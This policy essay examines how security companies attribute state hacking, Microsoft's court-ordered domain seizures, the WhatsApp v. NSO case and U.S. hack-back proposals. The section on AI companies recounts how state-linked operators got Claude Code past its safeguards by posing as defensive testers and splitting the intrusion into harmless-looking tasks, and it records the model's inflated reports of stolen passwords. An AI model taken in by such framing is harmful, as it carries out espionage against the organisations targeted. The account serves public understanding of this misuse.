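Unit 42's report on the Shadow Campaigns did not name China as the culprit. A week later, a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that a draft had linked the hackers to Beijing and that Palo Alto Networks executives had ordered the change. The executives reportedly feared reprisals against staff in China or customers elsewhere. In January 2026, Reuters had reported that China had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto.

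Palo Alto first replied, "Attribution is irrelevant." A spokeswoman then denied that the Chinese ban had anything to do with the wording, which she said reflected how best to inform and protect governments.

No draft has become public, so the claim rests on two anonymous sources and is contradicted by an on-the-record denial. The circumstances favour the sources. Palo Alto had blamed China for other attacks as recently as September 2025. It had five offices in China, and more than 70 people there listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Researchers at other companies readily linked similar activity to China. The Unit 42 analysts also seem to have been allowed to publish their evidence without stating their conclusion. They identified the provider behind the direct connections only by its network number, 9808, which public registers assign to China Mobile.

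If executives did soften the report, the company was using its discretion to avoid a conflict with a host state. Thomas Rid, a historian of attribution at Johns Hopkins University, told Reuters that companies with people on the ground have to consider whether they are putting those people at risk. The Strategist's *If we can’t name China’s cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves* urges companies to put the national interest before revenue. A company that took this advice would name more attackers, but it would also give foreigners more reason to see it as an instrument of its home state.

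Declining to name a state has not kept Palo Alto Networks out of trouble with China. In May 2026 the company again named no country when hackers exploited a flaw in its firewalls, although SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking* found that the evidence pointed to China. In August the Chinese authorities opened a review of the company's products. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) cited national security and the protection of critical infrastructure as the reasons. *China launches review of Palo Alto Networks* (Hess, 2026) points out that the review came amid wider disputes over supply chains and AI, so it may have had nothing to do with attribution.

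### Victims who are not customers

Commercial reports also give a distorted picture of who gets hacked. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), the political scientists Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared public reports by security companies with those of independent research centres, and traced how companies covered three campaigns against civil society. They found that companies neglected attacks on activists, journalists and similar groups. They argue that this happens because reports partly serve as advertising, and the buyers of expensive security products want to read about threats to organisations like their own. Scholars and officials who rely on these reports may conclude that states mostly spy on companies and on one another.

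This bias affects even careful reports. Mandiant found that 87 percent of APT1's victims were headquartered in English-speaking countries and took this as a sign of the group's mission. But an American company that investigates break-ins for paying clients would find many victims in English-speaking countries whatever the attackers were doing elsewhere. Deibert has a stake in the argument too, because he directs Citizen Lab, which specialises in studying attacks on civil society. The remedy that his work with colleagues suggests is still sensible, since a research centre without customers can investigate attacks on victims who cannot pay.

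### Chinese companies accuse American agencies

Chinese security companies have made the same kind of accusation against the United States. In March 2020 Qihoo 360 accused the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) of spying on Chinese aviation companies, research institutes and government bodies for eleven years. It matched malicious programs found in China with CIA tools that WikiLeaks had published in 2017, and noted that their developers seemed to keep American working hours. In September 2022 the company and a Chinese state agency, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. They again cited working hours, as well as the absence of attacks on American public holidays.

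Mandiant and Unit 42 used the same methods, and the leaked tools made parts of the Chinese case plausible. But *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024), by the American security company SentinelOne, found that Chinese accusations had relied heavily on old American leaks and that later ones often came with no technical evidence. It also found that some companies coordinated the timing of their reports with government agencies and state media. Companies that publish jointly with a state agency show little sign of using their own discretion.

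American companies are also reticent about their own government. In 2017 Symantec linked the tools in the same WikiLeaks leak to attacks on at least 40 targets in 16 countries, but it did not formally blame the CIA. Foreign companies usually reveal more about what a state's hackers are doing than domestic ones do.

### What an AI company sees

A security company usually reconstructs an attack from what the attackers leave behind. If the attackers use an AI company's model, that company receives their instructions as they work. When the model acts as an agent, running commands through other software, it also receives the result of each command and uses it to choose the next step. The company's records may therefore contain the targets, the attackers' code and stolen data, along with details of how the attackers registered, paid and connected. The company does not see what the attackers do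 without the model.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributing the campaign, which it had detected that September, to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence. The operators used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people approved the main decisions. The model sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed victims and the authorities.

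Anthropic could see directly how the attack worked, but outsiders cannot check its claim about China. It published no network addresses or malicious files, and did not explain how it had linked the users to the Chinese state. It also had less to lose by naming China than Palo Alto did, because it does not offer its models there, and it had already called for tighter American controls on chip exports to the country. None of this makes the attribution wrong, but readers have to take more of it on trust than they did with Mandiant's.

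Influence campaigns are easier for outsiders to check because the material they produce is public. OpenAI has reported on Russian and Iranian campaigns since 2024, including in October 2026. Its *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) described Russian operators who used its models to write political comments and to debug a program that posted on Telegram. OpenAI judged that none of the campaigns in that report had gained a meaningfully larger audience through its services. In August 2024 it closed the accounts of an Iranian operation, which Microsoft calls Storm-2035, that had used them to write articles about the American presidential election for websites posing as news outlets. Anyone can look for the articles, but linking them to text drafted in those accounts still depends on OpenAI's private records.

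Security companies can still study the traces that attackers leave, whoever runs the model. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) analyses the campaign's custom malware and credential theft. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, a freely available framework for AI agents. Such traces matter most when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, where no AI company can see their instructions.

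## Takedowns by court order

Unlike a public accusation, a takedown can interrupt an operation by depriving attackers of the domains, servers or accounts they rely on. A company can close accounts on its own service without permission, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but it has no such power over domains registered elsewhere, so American companies have turned to US civil courts. Since 2010 they have sued unidentified hackers, and judges have given them control of the hackers' domains after hearings the hackers did not know about.

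### Suing someone who will not come to court

A company that sues hackers must first show that they wronged it, although their targets were usually its customers. Dwyer, Peretti and Skahill explain how companies do this in *How to Fight Foreign Hackers With Civil Litigation* (2022). Two of the three are former Justice Department lawyers who now lead cybersecurity teams at a law firm, and they favour such suits.

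Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a break-in can sue, and the cost of responding counts as a loss. Microsoft therefore claims for what it spends on helping hacked customers and strengthening its defences. It also relies on trademark law, because hackers often register domain names such as rsshotmail.com that trick people into trusting a link. Companies usually add older common-law claims such as trespass to chattels, which is interference with another person's movable property. In these suits, that property is computers and software.

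Microsoft (2019) made ten such claims in its complaint against Thallium, its name for a group linked to North Korea. The defendants were "John Does 1-2", a placeholder for people the plaintiff cannot identify. Microsoft sued in the Eastern District of Virginia, where the registries for .com, .net and .org are based. A registry keeps the master list of all domains with a particular ending. Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction over the hackers, wherever they were, because they had used domains registered in Virginia and attacked computers there.

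The company files the case under seal, which keeps it off the public record, and asks for a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears only the company's side. If the hackers learned of the request, they could direct their infected machines to new domains before the judge signed the order.

The judge addresses the order to the registry, which will obey it even though the hackers will not. The registry changes its records so that each domain leads to a sinkhole, a server run by the company. Infected computers still contact the same domains for instructions but now reach the sinkhole, so the hackers can no longer communicate with them. The company does not enter the hackers' server, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would forbid. It can use connections to the sinkhole to compile a list of victims and warn them, often through their internet providers.

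The court then unseals the case, and the company has to notify the defendants. It emails the addresses they gave when they registered the domains, and may also publish the court papers online. In a June 2026 notice, Microsoft advised the unknown operators of a criminal service to consult a lawyer and warned that the court might rule against them by default. When nobody replies, the judge replaces the restraining order with a preliminary injunction and eventually grants a default judgment, which can make the company's control of the domains permanent. In the Thallium case, a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment eleven months after the complaint. Nobody objected, according to the *Order* (2021) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

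Because no defendant has questioned the evidence, a default judgment does not confirm a company's attribution in the way that a contested trial would.

### Waledac, No-IP and the bystanders

Microsoft first used a court-ordered takedown in February 2010, against Waledac, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control). A federal court ordered VeriSign, the .com registry, to switch off more than 270 domains without telling their owners. TheDomains' *Microsoft Gets Hundreds of Domains Shut Down by a Federal Court* (2010) quotes Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate, who feared "a form of vigilantism that entangles innocent victims". One owner, Stephen Paluck of Oregon, had already complained that he was doing nothing illegal with his site, Debtbgonesite.com, and wanted it back.

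A judge had approved the seizure, so "vigilantism" was not quite the right word. But the judge had seen only Microsoft's evidence, and an owner in Paluck's position could object only after losing his domain. Microsoft made a similar mistake on a larger scale in 2013, when it redirected 4,000 domains linked to Citadel, a program that stole bank details. Hundreds of those domains belonged to security researchers who were using them to study Citadel.

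The worst failure came in June 2014 and involved No-IP, a Nevada company that provides dynamic DNS, which gives a fixed name to a computer whose numerical address keeps changing. The service is useful both to people who run servers at home and to hackers. Microsoft told a federal judge in Nevada that No-IP had repeatedly failed to stop abuse of its service. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, Microsoft planned to take over the DNS for 23 of No-IP's most popular domains, block the names that hackers used and let all other traffic through. In its motion, as quoted by a reader of the security site DShield, Microsoft promised that legitimate activity would continue "with no disruption".

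Microsoft's servers failed to pass the legitimate traffic through. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that about four million names were offline, while No-IP said only about 2,000 were malicious. No-IP also said that Microsoft had never raised its concerns before 7 a.m. on 30 June, when someone served No-IP's chief executive with the court order at his home.

The usual argument for secrecy was weak in this case. Unlike an anonymous hacker, No-IP was a known American business that could have answered the accusations and warned the judge that Microsoft was about to take on the traffic of millions of users. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) accused Microsoft of misrepresenting No-IP to the court. Microsoft was more careful in a 2019 case against Iranian hackers. Its *New steps to protect customers from hacking* reported that Microsoft had worked with every domain company listed in the suit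 before filing it.

One-sided hearings are riskier when thousands of people share the domain a company wants to seize, because the judge has no way of discovering how the seizure would harm them without hearing from whoever runs the domain. The risk is lower for a lookalike domain such as onedrivemicrosoft.com, which is unlikely to have an innocent owner.

Notifying a domain's owner can also lead the owner to cooperate. In 2012 Microsoft took over a domain owned by a Chinese businessman, Peng Yong, and blocked 70,000 malicious subdomains. Peng then agreed to a settlement that let his company relaunch the domain if it identified and blocked such subdomains itself.

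### From criminals to intelligence services

By December 2021 Microsoft (2021) had filed 24 such lawsuits, five of them against state groups. It had taken more than 10,000 sites from criminals and nearly 600 from state hackers. The main suits against state groups, most of which appear in Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, are these:

| Group, by the name Microsoft used at the time | Linked state | Date | Main targets |
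|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium | Russia | August 2016 | Governments, armed forces, political organisations |
| Barium | China | October 2017 | Games and internet companies |
| Phosphorus | Iran | March 2019 | Officials, businesses, activists, journalists |
| Thallium | North Korea | December 2019 | Nuclear policy experts, officials, human rights groups |
| Nickel | China | December 2021 | Governments and campaign groups in 29 countries |
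| Bohrium | Iran | May 2022 | Government, transport and technology bodies |
| Star Blizzard | Russia | September 2024 | Campaign groups, think tanks, officials |

All seven groups are linked to adversaries of the United States. Microsoft picks the targets and the timing, but its power over the domains comes from an American court. Microsoft would find it much harder to persuade that court to hand over domains belonging to an American intelligence agency. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky took control of a dozen domains used by the US National Security Agency's malware, but only because the agency had let the registrations lapse and anyone could buy them.

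### The Fancy Bear case

Microsoft sued the Russian military intelligence group Fancy Bear, which it called Strontium, in Virginia on 3 August 2016. About a week earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the Kremlin had hacked the Democratic National Committee. According to Courthouse News, Microsoft's complaint included claims of computer fraud, trademark infringement and cybersquatting, which is registering a domain to exploit someone else's brand. The group, which Microsoft now calls Forest Blizzard, later hijacked DNS requests through home routers.

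The Daily Beast's *Putin's Hackers Now Under Attack—From Microsoft* gives the fullest account of what followed. Microsoft's suit did not name Russia and described the defendants only as a "sophisticated and well-resourced organization". A suit against Russia would have run into the immunity that foreign states generally have in American courts. By suing two John Does instead, Microsoft could disrupt a Russian intelligence operation without asking the judge to decide anything about Russia.

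Microsoft asked for control of 22 domains in a sealed motion. Fancy Bear had used one of them, actblues.com, against the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, and others in attempts to break into German energy companies. Judge Gerald Bruce Lee granted the request. Fancy Bear registered another batch almost as soon as Microsoft began redirecting the domains. By March 2017 Microsoft had returned to court five times and held 70 domains. To speed up the process, the court appointed a retired judge as a monitor to oversee the requests. Microsoft later asked the court to keep her on indefinitely at the company's expense.

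A monitor who understands the technology may scrutinise requests better than a busy judge, as Dwyer and colleagues argue. But she still hears only from Microsoft, and it is awkward that one party pays her.

The suit also gave Microsoft the power to demand records from other companies. Over nine months it issued 52 subpoenas in the United States and made 46 informal inquiries abroad, but it did not identify any of the hackers. The hackers had paid with bitcoin or prepaid cards, and the server logs led only to Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. Microsoft emailed the legal papers to the accounts behind the domains. A hidden tracker showed that someone had opened them at least 30 times, but nobody replied. In January 2017 the hackers registered a new domain using Microsoft's address and contact details, which the company took as a taunt.

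The sinkhole was more useful because its traffic revealed 122 victims that Microsoft had not known about. Microsoft began warning them through their internet providers.

Judge Lee granted a default judgment in August 2017. He ordered American registries to transfer the domains to Microsoft permanently but could only "respectfully request" the help of foreign ones, according to SC Magazine's *Judge rules Fancy Bear APT must forfeit malicious domains to Microsoft*. Because the .com registry is in Virginia, his order could redirect a .com domain for users everywhere, even if the hackers were in Moscow and their victims in Berlin. A Russian or Chinese court could use the same reasoning to give a local company any domains that American spies had registered there. Foreign governments also have reason to be uneasy because the sinkhole shows Microsoft which of their ministries have infected computers,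 without the ministries' consent.

Without a court order, though, a hacked ministry would usually stay connected to the hackers. The objection to an American court's role is therefore weakest when a domain has no use except hacking, as with most of Fancy Bear's lookalike domains.

Microsoft used the same procedure on 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to obtain an order for seven more domains. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberattacks targeting Ukraine* (2022) reports that Strontium was using them against Ukrainian institutions, including media organisations, and against American and European bodies involved in foreign policy. Microsoft believed that the hackers wanted long-term access to their targets' systems and hoped to support the invasion. It told the Ukrainian government about the attacks and its response.

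### Star Blizzard and the Justice Department

In 2024 Microsoft and the US government both acted against Star Blizzard, a hacking group that the British government and its allies have linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The group sends carefully researched phishing emails that appear to come from people its victims trust. Microsoft had counted 82 of its customers among the targets since January 2023, about one a week. Microsoft's *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats* (2024) recounts that a federal court in Washington unsealed an order on 3 October 2024 giving the company 66 of the group's domains. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 41 more under a criminal warrant from a court in California.

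Groups that Star Blizzard had attacked also took part. Microsoft's co-plaintiff was an association through which non-governmental organisations share information about threats. The research centre Citizen Lab and the digital rights group Access Now had investigated the hackers' phishing campaign against Russian and Western civil society (Citizen Lab, *Disrupting COLDRIVER*, 2024), and Access Now gave the court a declaration. Victims who could not have afforded a security company's services thus benefited from the work of Microsoft's lawyers.

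The Justice Department presented the seizures as an example of its national cyber strategy, while Microsoft said it was reinforcing UN norms on how states should behave online. Both descriptions fit. Dwyer and colleagues value private suits mainly because the department lacks the resources to pursue every network itself, and by that reasoning Microsoft was doing some of the government's work. But no official had to order Microsoft to act, and it had its own customers to protect. Cases like Star Blizzard are poor evidence of a company's independence because the company and the state both strongly want the same outcome.

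### Microsoft and Google since 2025

Microsoft has filed about 40 cases. The eight it lists after Star Blizzard, from November 2024 to June 2026, are all against criminal services, though states have an interest in some of them. In June 2026 Microsoft moved against Amadey, which gives criminals access to other people's computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. The Russian state group Secret Blizzard had used computers infected with Amadey to install its own malicious software on targets in Ukraine. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that the operation disrupted more than 200 command servers and cut the criminals off from over 18,000 victims' computers.

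Different people had developed the two programs, but Microsoft's investigators, helped by its AI assistant Copilot, found that the programs shared servers. The company could then treat the two operations as a single conspiracy under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written to fight organised crime. This approach lets a company act against several suppliers in one suit, but it also increases the number of people a judge may treat as conspirators without hearing from them.

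Other court orders in this period gave Microsoft control of many domains. In May 2025 it seized about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months. In September it seized 338 sites from RaccoonO365, which sold ready-made phishing kits (Microsoft, 2025). In early 2026 Microsoft, Europol and police forces seized 330 domains from a similar service, Tycoon 2FA.

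Google has also adopted this method. In 2025 it sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, for computer fraud and racketeering, and asked for the first order under seal (*Google LLC v. Does 1–25*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). In 2026 a new Google unit for disrupting hackers obtained court authority to take down dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. These networks route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from ordinary households. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang recommend such suits in *Cyber Offense* (2026) as a lawful alternative to attacking hackers' machines.

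Microsoft's May 2026 lawsuit against the criminal group Fox Tempest shows the limits of what a company can do without a court. The group sold digital certificates that made malicious software look trustworthy to Windows. According to Internet Cases (2026), Microsoft alleged that two of the defendants had set up more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get these certificates from its signing service. Microsoft could restrict use of that service on its own, but it went to court to act against the infrastructure the group ran elsewhere. It first obtained a restraining order and then asked for a preliminary injunction.

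A judge reviews a takedown only when it requires a court order, and the review is brief. A user whom a company locks out by mistake usually has to appeal to the company itself.

### How fast the hackers come back

State hackers usually return after a seizure, and Microsoft expects them to. It said the Nickel seizure would not stop that group from hacking. In its case against Phosphorus, the court issued four supplemental injunctions because the Iranian hackers kept rebuilding. Microsoft and its co-plaintiff seized 66 domains under the first Star Blizzard order and another 75 afterward, according to their law firm, Crowell & Moring. By mid-November 2024, about six weeks after the order became public, the group had changed its methods and was targeting WhatsApp accounts. Microsoft attributed the change to publicity about the group's methods in an update to *Star Blizzard increases sophistication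 and evasion in ongoing attacks* (2023), so the seizures may not have caused it.

The figures for Fancy Bear are harder to interpret. Microsoft took 70 domains in about the first seven months but only 21 more in the next two years, and its total was still not far above 100 in April 2022. The group may have grown tired of losing domains, and it may also have found ways around the lawsuit. In July 2017 a researcher at the security company ThreatConnect found about 60 more domains that probably belonged to Fancy Bear. Their names were more generic, and Microsoft has no trademark claim to a domain that doesn't contain its name. Some of the group's programs connected directly to a server's numerical address instead of using a domain.

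Replacing 70 domains at about $10 each would have cost Fancy Bear some $700. The group was set back more by having to set up servers again and by operations that failed because infected machines had stopped responding. An intelligence service can absorb these losses more easily than a criminal can. Dwyer and colleagues cite an estimate that 10,000 infected computers can earn a spammer $300,000 a month, income the spammer loses when the connection to those computers is cut.

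Takedowns of criminal services seem to have reduced some kinds of abuse, at least for a time. Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. According to Cahill (2024), Microsoft's law firm, the operation defied an injunction by reopening at a new domain, which Microsoft also seized. Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 percent. Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* reports that RedVDS, which rented out computers to fraudsters, lost more than 95 percent of its infrastructure after Microsoft acted in January 2026.

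Nearly all of these figures come from Microsoft or people working for it. The number of domains seized measures the company's effort, and would rise even if the hackers replaced each domain within an hour. The fall in sign-ups is better evidence, because Microsoft can count attempts on its own service, but criminals may have moved to another company's service. An independent test would have to compare attacks across many companies before and after a takedown, including attacks by groups that nobody had disrupted.

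Arrests have a more lasting effect, but they depend on the hackers' home government. Nigerian suspects in the RaccoonO365 case were arrested in December 2025, and an Egyptian court sent members of another phishing group to prison in February 2026. American prosecutors charged an FSB officer and another man linked to Star Blizzard in 2023, but Russia is unlikely to hand over people accused of working for it.

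### WhatsApp against NSO Group

A company that sells hacking tools to states is easier to hold to account in court. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. In October 2019, Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO for using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 users, including journalists, human rights activists and dissidents.

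NSO did appear in court, and argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in November 2021, ruling that a private company does not gain a state's immunity by having states as clients, as Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* explains. NSO's attempt to have the Supreme Court overturn the ruling failed in January 2023. WhatsApp could therefore challenge operations carried out for foreign governments without suing those governments.

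The trial court found NSO liable in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages in 2025 (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). On 17 October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). That left a final judgment of $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025).

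The ban was worse for NSO than the fine. The company had told the judge that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*). In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal because the company had not shown that it was likely to win on liability (MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025)). The appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, when the Knight Institute filed a brief on the threat to free expression and the press. Eleven organisations supported WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

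The case also answers some doubts about American courts. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* argues that the United States has a clear interest in such disputes because the attacks exploited servers in California, and notes that NSO's witnesses testified there. The court heard both sides before it ruled, which no court has done in Microsoft's suits against state hackers. But its order binds only NSO. The governments that bought Pegasus were not defendants and can look for another supplier.

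## Hacking back

A court order can redirect a hacker's domains, but it leaves the hacker's servers running, with the stolen files and attack tools still on them. Some companies and politicians therefore favour hacking back, which means entering or damaging an attacker's computers without their owner's consent. American law has long forbidden companies to do this, but in August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which selected companies would do it for the government.

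### Where defence becomes hack-back

A company can do a lot against intruders without leaving its own network. It can set up a honeypot, a decoy such as a server full of worthless files, and watch whoever breaks in. Lawfare describes hack-back as action on someone else's network, so a honeypot would not count.

Beacons come closer to hacking back. A company can hide a link in a decoy document so that when a thief opens the file, the thief's own software sends the company an ordinary web request, which reveals the computer's address. A beacon that installs a program on the thief's computer and searches it is hacking back.

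Redirecting a domain is not hack-back, because the registry changes only its own records. But once infected machines connect to the company's sinkhole, the company may be able to send them a command that deletes the malware. This would probably help the owners, but it alters their computers without their consent. The FBI obtained a warrant before it removed backdoors from hundreds of American mail servers in 2021.

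Wiping an attacker's server or flooding it with traffic until it fails is plainly hack-back. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* lists flooding attacks, retaliatory malware and covert access among the actions American law has traditionally kept companies from taking.

Attackers often use computers they don't own. They rent servers from hosting companies or take over strangers' machines, as Forest Blizzard did with home routers. Investigators who break into a server to copy it are hacking back, but getting the same copy from the hosting company that owns the server is ordinary cooperation.

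### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Microsoft sues hackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also bars Microsoft from hacking them in return. The act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation and has no exception for self-defence, so a victim who breaks into a server to recover stolen files may commit the same offence as the thief. A breach can lead to criminal charges as well as a lawsuit.

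The ban on hacking back mainly protects the people whose machines hackers route their attacks through. The owner of a hijacked server cannot tell a well-meaning intruder from another criminal, and may have to pay for the same investigation and repairs in either case.

The act does exempt authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement agencies. *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Cooley, says it is unclear how far this exemption covers a private company working for such an agency, a question on which the August 2026 programme depends.

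### Google and the computer in Taiwan

Google seems to have hacked back after the attack it detected in December 2009. *The New York Times* reported the following month that Google's engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan they suspected was the source. They found evidence there of attacks on more than 30 other companies and alerted American intelligence and law enforcement officials. Google's public announcement mentioned other victims but not the computer in Taiwan.

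The newspaper's account did not establish whether the computer's owner had agreed to the entry or whether any official had approved it beforehand. Without such permission, Google probably broke American law and perhaps Taiwanese law. American prosecutors brought no public charges, but that did not make the practice legal. They may have been reluctant to prosecute a victim who had just given the government valuable intelligence.

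By looking inside one machine, Google apparently learned of victims it could not have found from its own logs, which shows why companies are tempted to hack back. Going further would have been dangerous, because the evidence led from Taiwan to mainland China. If the engineers had wiped the computer, they would have destroyed evidence and perhaps a bystander's files, and the attackers could have moved to another machine.

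### Proposals to change the law

In 2017 US Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill. It would have allowed victims of a persistent attack to enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. They would have had to notify the FBI first. The bill would have given them a defence against criminal charges but not against civil suits, and it would not have protected anyone who destroyed other people's data or endangered public health. Graves reintroduced it in 2019, but Congress never passed it.

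Other proposals would revive the letter of marque, a government licence from the age of sail that let a private ship attack enemy shipping and keep part of what it captured. The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant these letters. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to grant them to hackers, who would share the profits with the government. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) says the bill was not advancing when the White House announced its own programme four weeks later.

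The White House had been moving in this direction for months. Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported that a draft national strategy would enlist companies against criminal and state-sponsored hackers. The final version, released on 6 March 2026, promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". IBTimes UK's *Hack Back* (2026) pointed out that this did not explicitly authorise hack-back.

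European officials asked about the wording later that month at a conference in Prague. Thomas Lind, an adviser in the White House cyber office, replied, "That does not mean hack back, that does not mean letters of marque." In Washington the same day, his superior, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, denied that the government wanted companies to run offensive campaigns, according to The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation*. He wanted them to share what they could see of attackers' activity.

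Five months later the president ordered a programme in which companies would run offensive operations. *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (Geller, 2026) reports that Cairncross was defending it by September. Lind's denial is still accurate if hack-back means companies attacking on their own initiative. Cairncross's denial was broader and is hard to reconcile with the programme.

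### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The order is a presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It directs the National Coordination Center, a federal body for fighting cross-border crime, to create the programme. A classified annex contains part of the guidance, including rules for choosing targets and for keeping operations from interfering with those of other agencies.

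Only private American companies can take part. Each must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The memorandum calls for standards on technical skill, past performance, staff and premises, and for both large companies and small specialist ones to be eligible. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would lose if it broke its contract. The memorandum leaves that decision to the departments, although Cooley describes the bond as compulsory.

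The programme covers two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a computer without its owner's permission to collect information. It may briefly disrupt or manipulate the system if necessary to get in. In a cyber effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. The definition includes industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery.

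Two executive directors, one from each department, run the programme. They must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text does not settle whether a more senior official could approve such an operation.

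The target must be a foreign group that commits computer crime against the US government or against American people, companies or interests. A group does not qualify if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under the direction of one. Officials are to assume that a group has no such connection unless clear intelligence shows that it does.

Law firms describe the programme differently. Cooley calls it "hack back", while *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) describes government-supervised operations. Both descriptions are accurate, because the companies will enter other people's computers without consent but may not do so on their own authority.

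A participating company is therefore closest to a contractor of the US government, and Hardy also sees the memorandum as a contractor programme. The company can decline, and it has some influence over the choice of targets because it can propose operations. It may also have commercial agreements with businesses that supply information about threats. For example, a bank that has lost money to a gang could give its evidence to a participating company, which could then propose an attack on that gang. The company must disclose such agreements, but officials would still have to judge whether a proposal served the public or mainly the bank.

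### Who pays when an operation goes wrong

The government says participating companies will comply with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because they will act under federal control, as part of law enforcement. According to Hardy, no court has tested this reading of the Act's exemption. He thinks this reading explains why the programme sits within law enforcement, while military and intelligence agencies only coordinate.

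A company that damages the wrong server could therefore face an American lawsuit, and would first have to show that the exemption covers it. The memorandum also creates no right that a company or an injured outsider could enforce against the US government. Cooley adds that most countries have their own hacking laws, and a contract with the US government gives no immunity from them. Such a contract could promise to cover a company's losses, but it would not stop a foreign prosecutor from charging the company's employees.

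The programme seems to have started slowly. The directors had until 11 October 2026 to set its operating procedures. Four days after that deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still moving to fill its leadership posts and had not resolved how to pay the companies or what protection to give them. The directors' first report on the programme is due in February 2027.

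These delays matter because the most capable companies may also face the greatest risks. Microsoft already obtains domains through court orders, which protect it, and it has customers and staff in many of the countries whose computers it might have to enter. A small company with only American clients would be less exposed, but it might not understand the systems it was attacking as well. Hardy doubts that the memorandum offers enough money to attract the talent the programme needs.

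### Gangs with a state behind them

The distinction between criminals and governments is clearest for military units. Unit 61398 and Fancy Bear would not qualify as targets because both belong to armed forces. But many criminal groups work mostly for themselves and do occasional favours for a government, or pay officials to leave them alone.

The word "wholly" means that the memorandum still covers many of these groups. A gang that spends half its time on ransomware and half on espionage for a security service is not wholly under that service's direction. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser at US Cyber Command, told Cybersecurity Dive that many proxies fit this description because governments call on them as they please. The outlet cites Evil Corp, a Russia-linked group with close government ties. Hardy objects that the memorandum excludes the state-linked hackers who do the most damage. That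 is true of the military units, but the memorandum could probably cover Evil Corp.

The presumption that a group is independent lowers the barrier further. Analysts may suspect that a group answers to a government but lack clear intelligence to prove it, and under the memorandum officials are then to treat the group as independent. Unit 42 was able to link a group to a state only after the attackers had made mistakes for months, whereas the programme would start by assuming there was no such link.

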